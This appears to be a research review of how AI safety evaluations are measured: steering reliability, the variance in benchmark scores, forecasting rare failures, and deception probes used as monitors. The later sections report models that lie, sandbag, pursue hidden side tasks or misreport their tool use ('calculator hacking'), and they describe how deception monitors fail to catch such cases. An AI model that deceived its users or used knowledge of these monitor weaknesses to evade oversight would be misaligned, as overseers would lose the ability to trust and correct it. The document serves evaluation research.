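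In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the scores, but the model's text often became incoherent or off-topic.

### Predicting when steering will work

A steering vector is an average of differences between activations, and it may not resemble any of them. For example, if activations had only two numbers and two questions gave differences of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average would be (1, 0), which points roughly the same way as both. Differences of (1, 5) and (1, −5) also average to (1, 0), but each is almost at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between each difference and the average, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is about 0.7 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

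Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 datasets in Llama-2-7b and found two properties of a dataset that predicted larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable samples, which are inputs that steering shifts in the opposite direction to the one intended. The first was that the differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer were more similar to their average. The second was that the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering direction.

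Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extend this to newer models in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They divide the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance of the activations within each kind of answer. This signal-to-noise ratio is high when the activations for the two kinds of answer are far apart and each group is tightly clustered. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for a little over half of its variance. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true direction, the ratio closely tracked how well the vector had recovered it, which may explain why the ratio predicts steering. They did not test whether increasing the separation would improve steering.

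A direction with good separation can still have the opposite of the intended effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies directions in the outputs of attention heads that detect a concept well but reliably suppress it when researchers add them.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a different predictor. It applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer and counts how often the right answer already comes first. In 24 carefully matched sets of two-answer questions, this count predicted the strength of steering with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. But when the sets differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

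All these measures describe a dataset or a concept, so an auditor can use them to tell that a vector is unreliable, but not to identify the inputs on which it will fail. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, made predictions for single prompts. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question, on 50 prompts at many strengths. Another language model judged each of the 1.4 million responses. Steering counted as successful if the response showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently, which happened in 11% to 23% of cases, depending on the model and method.

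Their predictor compares the activations at the first few tokens of a steered response with and without steering, then predicts whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. On concepts it had not seen in training, it scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It uses evidence from the individual response, interpreted using patterns from many others. The results also limit the argument against averages, because success varied less between prompts than between concepts.

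Some researchers have stopped using the same steering vector for every input. *IDEEA* (2026) treats the shared direction as a central limitation of ordinary steering and proposes a direction that depends on the input.

### The effect of irrelevant text

Opposite effects also occur when nobody edits the activations. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed meaningless text before exam and trivia questions. They built ten texts of 10,000 tokens each from made-up words of random letters. Each of eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, 20 times per question without the extra text and twice with each of the ten texts. The individual effect Δᵢ is the change in how often the model answered question *i* correctly when the text was added.

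GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark. Its accuracy on single questions changed more, and some other models were much less stable. The table gives results for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in percentage points. "Worst-tenth loss" is the average fall in accuracy on the tenth of questions that the text harmed most. The last two columns are corrected for chance.

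| Model | Average effect | Mean absolute effect, uncorrected | Chance alone | Mean absolute effect, corrected | Worst-tenth loss, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

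The 13.6 and the 53.2 are the highest figures for any model on any of the four benchmarks. Gemini's 13.6 is a poor example of hidden instability, because its average also rose by 8.5 points. The gains must have come to about 11 points per question and the losses to only 2.5. Mistral's result is more worrying because its average fell by 3 points, while the chance of a right answer fell by more than half in the worst tenth of questions (19 questions).

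These changes could be random. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 percentage points on average even if nothing has changed. Such differences cancel out in an ordinary average but inflate a mean absolute effect, which ignores their sign. Picking the worst tenth of questions also favors those that came out worse by chance.

To estimate how much chance contributes, Zhang and colleagues drew random samples for each question from the 20 runs without extra text. They treated one sample as the baseline and the others as if they came from the ten texts. Since none of these runs included extra text, any difference between the samples was due to chance. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average for each measure from the observed figure. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, chance accounted for almost half of the uncorrected effect.

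The subtraction is approximate and tends to remove too much where the real effects are large. If a question's accuracy truly falls by 50 points, chance is as likely to make the fall look smaller as larger, so chance adds almost nothing to the average size of the change. A separate check avoids this problem by using half of the runs to pick the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss. By this measure, Mistral's loss on GPQA was 61.7 points instead of 53.2, although with so few questions the plausible range is 40 to 75.

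The text has real effects on particular questions, because the same questions tended to change in both halves of the data. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the correlation between the two halves averaged 0.73 within a model. Between different models, the average correlation was 0.00, so an auditor can't use one model's vulnerable questions to predict another's. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall.

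Δᵢ is itself an average over ten texts, each of which makes a new input when combined with the question. One text might help on a question where another hurts, but two runs per text are too few to tell. The choice of text seems to matter. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by a text of 10 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by texts of 10,000 tokens.

These experiments probably overstate the problem for models as people now use them. Most of the models answered without reasoning first, and the rest used the least reasoning possible. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 reason even a little, its instability fell sharply, although it still did much worse on some questions. The researchers did not test OpenAI's newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. They also did not measure misbehaviour, so the experiments can't show whether irrelevant text makes a model refuse some harmful requests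 more often and others less.

### Claims about averages and claims about one prompt

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about what tends to occur together, intervention questions are about what happens if we change something, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) distinguishes the last two by calling interventions "population-level operations", whereas a counterfactual starts from something that actually happened.

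In their 2026 position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply these levels to a model's refusals. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the two are associated. If changing those activations raises the refusal rate over a set of prompts, the researcher has shown the effect of an intervention under the tested conditions. At the counterfactual level, the researcher takes one prompt that got round the model's safety training and asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse it.

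Activation patching studies usually report an average effect over prompts. According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers often describe the result as "the mechanism", which suggests that the model needed the patched components to produce its answer. But the average doesn't establish what would have happened on a specific input without them. Similarly, a vector that raises honesty on average lets researchers influence honesty, but this doesn't show that the model uses that direction to represent honesty. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

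They are cautious about counterfactuals, which they consider largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and they leave open when patching can answer them. For a model's output scores, the difficulty seems smaller than their caution suggests. Rerunning the model on the same input reproduces the scores apart from rounding, so a second run with one activation changed shows what the scores would have been under that change. The auditor still has to specify the change exactly, including what replaces the activation and which later components may respond.

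A counterfactual about one sampled reply is harder. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of complying with a harmful request, steering would reduce this to 20%, and on one occasion the unsteered model complied. Whether steering would have prevented this depends on how we treat the randomness in sampling. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the model complies if the number is below its probability of complying. Since the model complied, the number was below 0.3. If we keep the same number, steering would have led to a refusal only if the number was between 0.2 and 0.3, which has a probability of one third. If we draw a new number, the probability of refusal with steering is 80%.

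The second answer fits *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), which shows that, given only the prompt, a language model's counterfactual probabilities take the same form as its ordinary ones but mean something different. Under either answer, the individual effect on the request is a fall of 10 percentage points, which an auditor can estimate from repeated runs. This effect applies only to that request, and steering might make the model more likely to comply with the next one.

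## What an average score on a safety evaluation supports

A company deciding whether to release a model has to consider the total harm from all its uses, not the risk on one request. If the model will handle N inputs, and input *x* leads to misbehaviour with probability m(x), the expected number of failures is the sum of m(x) over all the inputs. This equals N × M, where M is the average of m(x). If M is 0.1% and the model is used a billion times, the company should expect a million failures. This total is the same whether every input carries a little of the risk or a few inputs carry all of it. If some failures do more damage than others, the company can use an average weighted by severity.

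Estimating M doesn't require the inputs to be alike, provided that the auditor draws them at random from the model's real use. If the auditor runs each of *n* such inputs once, the estimate has a standard error of

√[M(1 − M)/n]

however much m(x) varies. With 100,000 inputs and a true rate of 0.1%, this is 0.01 percentage points. If the auditor runs each input *k* times, the squared standard error is

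variance of m(x) / n + average of m(x)[1 − m(x)] / (nk)

For a fixed total of *nk* runs, the second term is constant, and the first is smallest when *n* is as large as possible. An auditor who wants only the average should use a new input for every run. Studying individual cases requires repeating inputs, which makes the average less precise for the same number of runs.

This case for averages is weakest in assuming that inputs are drawn at random. Most safety tests use inputs that someone wrote or selected to be difficult, as OpenAI did for its simulated workplaces, so their failure rates don't estimate how often users will encounter a failure.

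### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI picked random user messages from real conversations with an earlier model, deleted everything after each message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. After each release, the same grader examined the new model's real conversations to check how well the test had predicted its behaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

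The researchers compared replay with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Among the kinds both methods covered, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases and the standard test in 54%. Prompts that made one model misbehave are evidently a poor guide to whether the next model will misbehave more or less often in ordinary use.

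Replay was less impressive at predicting the rates themselves. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some of this probably reflects lasting differences between common and rare kinds of misbehaviour, which a forecaster could capture by assuming that rates would not change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, that assumption was about as accurate as replay overall. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers found no support for their preregistered hypothesis that it would be more accurate. Replay did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was closer for 8.

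The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

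They also found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during these periods. So a rate may not be stationary even when the weights stay fixed, and a forecast based on conversations from spring may be out of date by autumn.

Models often recognise artificial tests as tests, which gives replay a further advantage. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from each standard evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses replay in its safety reviews before a release. Outside auditors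 can't see its users' conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

An auditor who draws inputs at random may still use a single wording of the instructions, a single grader and a single set of software. The usual margin of error does not account for those choices. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains this problem, which psychologists who study language met decades ago, with a thought experiment that Herbert Clark made famous in 1973 and credited to Edmund Coleman. Two researchers want to know whether people handle nouns or verbs better. Each picks some nouns and verbs and tests them on many people. One finds a clear advantage for nouns and the other for verbs,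 although there is no difference across the whole language. Both results are correct for the words tested, but the researchers wrongly assume that any other words would have given the same result. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Testing more people on the same words would not correct it.

Ball and colleagues demonstrated the fallacy by asking GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list that repeated two words, such as "mango" and "peach". They used 500 new random lists for each version of the task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

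| List length | Original version | Question placed after the list | "Airedale" and "aspidistra" instead | About 70% "mango" instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 |

For lists of 20 words, accuracy on the original version is 48.2%, with a conventional margin of error of ±4.4 points. Moving the question to the end raises accuracy by 28 points. The margin covers only differences between random lists, so sampling more lists would shrink it without making 48.2% a better estimate of counting accuracy in general. The effects are also hard to predict, since having more mangoes lowers accuracy on lists of 20 but raises it on lists of 30.

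Models newer than GPT-4 may count reliably however the question is asked. But the fallacy lies in how researchers generalise, so an auditor can commit it with any model whose behaviour depends on a detail that the test holds fixed. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, proposes statistical models that make the assumptions behind such generalisations explicit. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the report distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", or performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", or performance across a broader population of similar questions. A test can measure benchmark accuracy very precisely and still give a poor estimate of generalized accuracy.

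### Where the uncertainty in a score comes from

Auditors can measure how much each choice matters by varying several at once. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls this approach total evaluation error. It treats each score as an overall mean plus separate contributions from the input, the wording, the judge (the language model that grades the output), their combinations, and chance. With N inputs, V wordings, J judges and R repetitions, the variance of the average score is roughly

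inputs/N + wordings/V + judges/J + (inputs × judges)/(NJ) + … + repetitions/(NVJR)

where each name stands for the variance from that source. More inputs reduce only the terms divided by N. Suppose that differences between inputs have a variance of 0.04, that judges differ from one another with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that the auditor uses one judge. With 100 inputs, the conventional standard error is 2.0 points and the true one is 3.6. With 10,000 inputs, the conventional figure falls to 0.2, but the true one is still 3.0.

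Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm. Three judges graded 141 responses from four models, using several wordings of the grading instructions. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements between judges over particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge added 12.4%. Differences between the responses accounted for 20.8%, while wording alone and repetition each contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

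The sources of variance rank differently on other tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and all the terms involving wording accounted for only 2.7%. But the 2.7% depends on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, an omission that caused the software to cut off many responses. If the cut-off responses had been included and counted as wrong, the share from wording would have been 70%.

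Ignoring these sources makes published scores look too certain. In the safety test and another on political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. A simulation used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. An interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time performed reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but contained it only 78% of the time with 2,000. As the sample grew, the interval narrowed around the result from one judge with one set of instructions.

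Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, ask how many wordings a test needs. They call a sample of *n* wordings reliable if

P(|sample value − value over all equivalent wordings| > 0.01) < 0.1

for both the average score and its variance. All equivalent wordings are too many to run, so they use 100 as a stand-in and look for the smallest *n* that satisfies the condition. That number depended on both the benchmark and the model. When they tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks, the models' ranges often overlapped so much that there was no clear winner, and anyone who wanted a particular ranking could have picked a wording that produced it.

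Chance is a large source of variation for a single response, as Messing notes, but it nearly disappears from an average over many responses. The tiny contribution of repetition on AILuminate therefore does not show that models respond to an input the same way every time. Chance still matters when the question is about one input.

### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose an auditor has dealt with all these problems and knows that a model fails on 0.1% of real inputs. As in the earlier example of a 2% rate, the model could be evenly risky, failing one time in a thousand on every input, or patchy, always failing on one input in a thousand and never on the rest. If the auditor runs 100,000 random inputs once each, either kind of model would produce about 100 failures.

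The auditor can tell the two models apart cheaply by running the 100 failed inputs again, ten times each. The evenly risky model will fail about once in these 1,000 runs and the patchy model every time. For cases in between, the expected failure rate in the second round is

average of m(x)² / average of m(x)

because an input's chance of failing in the first round, and so of entering the second, is proportional to m(x).

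The difference matters when someone repeats a request. With the evenly risky model, a user who gets a bad answer can ask again, but someone who wants a harmful answer can also keep asking, and has a 63% chance of getting one within 1,000 attempts. With the patchy model, a user with one of the bad inputs gets a bad answer every time, and an attacker whose request fails has to find a different one. If the bad inputs have something in common, such as a dialect or a medical condition, the same people will get all the bad answers.

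A developer looking for the cause of the failures would also proceed differently in the two cases. In the patchy model, the developer can reproduce each failure, compare the failing inputs with similar ones that work, and look for the circuit or training data responsible. In the evenly risky model, the inputs that happened to fail are no riskier than the others, so any feature they shared would be due to chance. The developer would do better to change how the software draws tokens or to add a check on every output.

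Small models fall between these extremes when they receive harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and ran each request 20 times across four temperatures. A language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. The unstable requests were concentrated in certain subjects. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of requests for copyrighted material, while at least 16 agreed for all 15 requests about self-harm.

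For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time. According to *Black-Box Reliability Certification*, testing an input once gives an unbiased estimate of its risk, but the estimate is noisiest when both verdicts are equally likely, so mismatches should occur mostly on those inputs.

 For such inputs, *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) compares a single test to a coin flip.

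Some of the label changes came from the judge, not the model. More importantly, 20 runs are too few to reveal a small risk. A request with a 0.1% chance of compliance would produce a compliant answer in only 2% of 20-run tests, so a request that Larsen found perfectly stable could still be as risky as a request to the evenly risky model.

### When a test finds no failures

If the true failure rate is M, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − M)ⁿ. The largest rate that an auditor can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

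(1 − M)ⁿ = 0.05, so M ≈ 3/n

An auditor who tests 3,000 random inputs and finds no failures can conclude, by what statisticians call the rule of three, that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. A rate just under that limit would produce almost a million failures in a billion uses. The auditor would need three billion tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a billion uses would lead to no more than one failure on average.

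The 3,000 runs must use different inputs. If the auditor runs 300 inputs ten times each, the evenly risky model has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, but the patchy model has a 74% chance, because the test has only 300 chances to include a bad input. Running one input 3,000 times without a failure puts an upper limit of about 0.1% on the risk of that input, but no limit on the risk of any other.

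Williams and colleagues point out that even a replay of one million real conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, yet it would happen around 100 times in a billion conversations. They suggest oversampling the kinds of conversation where failures are more likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This works only if the auditor knows roughly which kinds those are.

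### Forecasting failures from near misses

An input that hasn't produced a failure can still provide evidence about rare failures, because its m(x) may be small but measurable. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the riskiest input among many more than they test. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger. If p(n) is the probability that only one input in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

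−log p(n) ≈ C × n^(−α)

where C and α are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest inputs in the test.

Suppose that one input in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. For one input in *n*, the exponent has halved as *n* grew tenfold. If this pattern continues, one input in 10,000 will have a probability above 10⁻² (1%), and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 10%. An auditor who ran 1,000 test inputs once each would almost certainly see no failures, but could still forecast that wider use would include inputs that fail one time in ten.

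Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests per substance and, in most experiments, calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's scores, which takes much less computation than sampling outputs. Across all settings tested, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of only the highest.

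In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each request and counted how many contained a key piece of the instructions. This count is closer to what an auditor wants to know, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. For the worst instruction, the average error was 5 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

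They distinguish the riskiest single request from the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* requests is run once:

1 − [1 − m(x₁)] × [1 − m(x₂)] × … × [1 − m(xₙ)]

The chance of at least one failure across many requests can be high even if no single request is especially dangerous. A million requests that each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. A developer who looked only for especially dangerous inputs would find none and miss this risk, but a claim about the whole population of requests would reveal it.

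However, the forecasts depend on single inputs, since a failure count of zero doesn't show which inputs came close to causing a failure. They also assume that future inputs will come from the same source as the test inputs, but attackers change their requests in response to what works. Finally, they assume that the riskiest inputs follow the same curve as the rest. If a model misbehaved only after a particular phrase, the near misses in a sample without that phrase would give no warning of it.

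## Whether a monitor validated on a dataset can be trusted on one conversation

A company that cannot rule out rare failures before release can still look for them afterwards by running a monitor on every conversation. Each reading concerns one conversation, but developers measure the monitor's accuracy on a dataset of other conversations. That accuracy applies to a particular conversation only if the monitor works about as well on conversations of that kind as on the dataset overall.

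### Training a probe and setting its threshold

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They began with prompts labelled as attacks or as harmless. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each prompt while the researchers saved the activations of a middle layer at every token. Their simplest probe averages these activations over the prompt and computes a score

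s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x̄ + b)))

Here *w* · x̄ is the sum of the average activations x̄ weighted by the coefficients *w*, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average penalty. The penalty for a prompt with score *s* is −log(*s*) if the prompt is an attack and −log(1 − *s*) if it is harmless. An attack with a score of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.1, and an attack with a score of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.3.

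A lower alarm threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on a separate set of labelled prompts. Because attacks are very rare in real use, they weighted a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks.

The rarity of attacks also affects how likely a flagged prompt is to be an attack. The probe they selected raised false alarms on 0.7% of short, harmless coding prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If these rates held in use and one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, then out of a million prompts the probe would flag about 91 of the 100 attacks and about 7,000 harmless prompts. A flagged prompt would therefore have a 1.3% chance of being an attack, and an operator would need a second check before acting on it. Kramár and colleagues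 tested having a language model re-examine the prompts that the probe was unsure about. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a lie, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting as half:

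AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

A value of 1 means every lie scores higher than every honest answer, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means honest answers tend to score higher than lies.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at the threshold a monitor uses. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on answers in which Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing something hazardous that it did know. The probe had an AUROC of 0.936, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. The lies scored higher than most honest answers to similar questions, but none reached the threshold, which had been set on different text.

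A mistake in setting the threshold can also go unnoticed. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

### A score that reflects only the kind of conversation

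Suppose a company's model helps with coding in half of its conversations and negotiates prices in the other half. It deceives the user in 10% of the coding conversations and 90% of the negotiations. A probe scores every coding conversation 0.1 and every negotiation 0.9. To find the probe's AUROC, we pair each deceptive conversation with each honest one.

| Deceptive conversation | Honest conversation | Share of pairs | Contribution to AUROC |
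|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Coding | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Negotiation | Negotiation | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.045 (tie) |
| Coding | Coding | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.045 (tie) |
| Coding | Negotiation | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 |

The total AUROC is 0.90, but within each kind of conversation it is 0.50, because every pair is a tie. The score is also perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the conversations that score 0.9 are deceptive. The probe would help an operator decide which kinds of conversation to investigate, but an operator who already knows that a conversation is a negotiation would learn nothing from it.

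Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula, which resembles the covariance split:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within kinds + (1 − λ) × AUROC between kinds

λ is the share of positive–negative pairs in which both cases are of the same kind. In the example λ is 0.18, so the pooled figure mostly measures how well the probe tells coding from negotiation.

Bulut found the same pattern in real data. Some researchers have reported that a probe can predict from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether it will solve a maths problem. Bulut rebuilt the closest published example using 128 problems that a small reasoning model had attempted 256 times each. With the problems pooled, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUROC averaged 0.496, about chance, across the 22 problems with enough successes and failures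 to compare. The probe had detected how hard each problem was rather than whether a particular attempt would fail. A predictor that used only the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem reached 0.981 on the pooled data.

A probe trained on differences within problems did slightly better than chance at later tokens, with an AUROC of 0.556 at best, so the activations contain a little information about the attempt. But the usual design uses only one attempt per problem, which makes λ zero, and then even a very high AUROC can't show that a probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

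The lies that Al Zami and colleagues studied closely resemble the coding and negotiation example. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A monitor that flagged every denial as a lie would get an AUROC of 0.916 without using the activations.

### Holding the topic and the wording fixed

To test whether a probe detects more than wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." One of their probes used the average difference in activations between role-played deceivers and role-played honest characters. Its AUROC fell from 0.912 on the whole dataset to 0.721 on these answers. Even 0.721 is less impressive than it seems, because with the most extreme 2.5% excluded, 1,000 random directions in the same activations had AUROCs of up to 0.733.

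Another detector was tested on a single scripted denial, which was a lie when the model could answer the question and honest when nobody could. It scored 0.793, above the random range. It also scored clearly above the random range on a Mistral model and narrowly above it on a Qwen model, but not on a Gemma model, where there were only 34 lies to test. Because the lies and the honest denials followed different questions, the detector may be responding partly to the questions instead of to what the model knows.

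Matched pairs can remove that difference too. *CG-Probes* (2026), which deals with grading patients' queries, points out that a probe can easily separate queries about liver metastases from queries about parking, whatever it is supposed to measure. The paper therefore pairs each query with a higher-grade one on the same topic. It also keeps each topic entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that the probe can't succeed by memorising topics.

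Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built pairs of replies to the same prompt. They chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. They ran each prompt up to 16 times to get one reply that followed the hint and one that kept the model's original answer. Both replies address the same question, so a probe can't use the topic to tell them apart. In Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, their most flexible probe separated the two kinds of reply almost perfectly.

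Comparisons within one conversation are possible when a model starts to misbehave partway through. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one, and labelled the step where each agent began the hidden task. In one run shown in full, the probe's score crosses the threshold at exactly that step. An auditor could calculate an AUROC for each run from the probe's scores before and after that step, then report how many runs fall near 0.5.

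### Probes on new kinds of deception

Probes usually do well on test cases that resemble their training data, so a monitor's performance on cases that don't is more relevant evidence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on simple facts, such as a statement about blue whales. They wrote each fact into the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on quite different tests, in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed.

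Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 but ranged from 0.984, on a game that involved lying, to 0.374, on questions where the model was under pressure to contradict known facts. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers chose the best of many training instructions for each dataset, but they chose after seeing the test results. To match a probe to a type of deception, an operator would need to know in advance which type to expect.

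*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) helps explain the gap. Its probe had AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three new tests, while probes trained on each test reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations contained the information needed to recognise the new lies, but the original probe used the wrong direction. A probe with a moderate AUROC can also catch very few lies at a strict threshold. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72 on unfamiliar data and caught only 2% to 8% of deceptive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

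Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models told to lie with models they had trained to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. For detectors based on activations or on the model's output probabilities, the median was 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected models whose hidden beliefs were visible there. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

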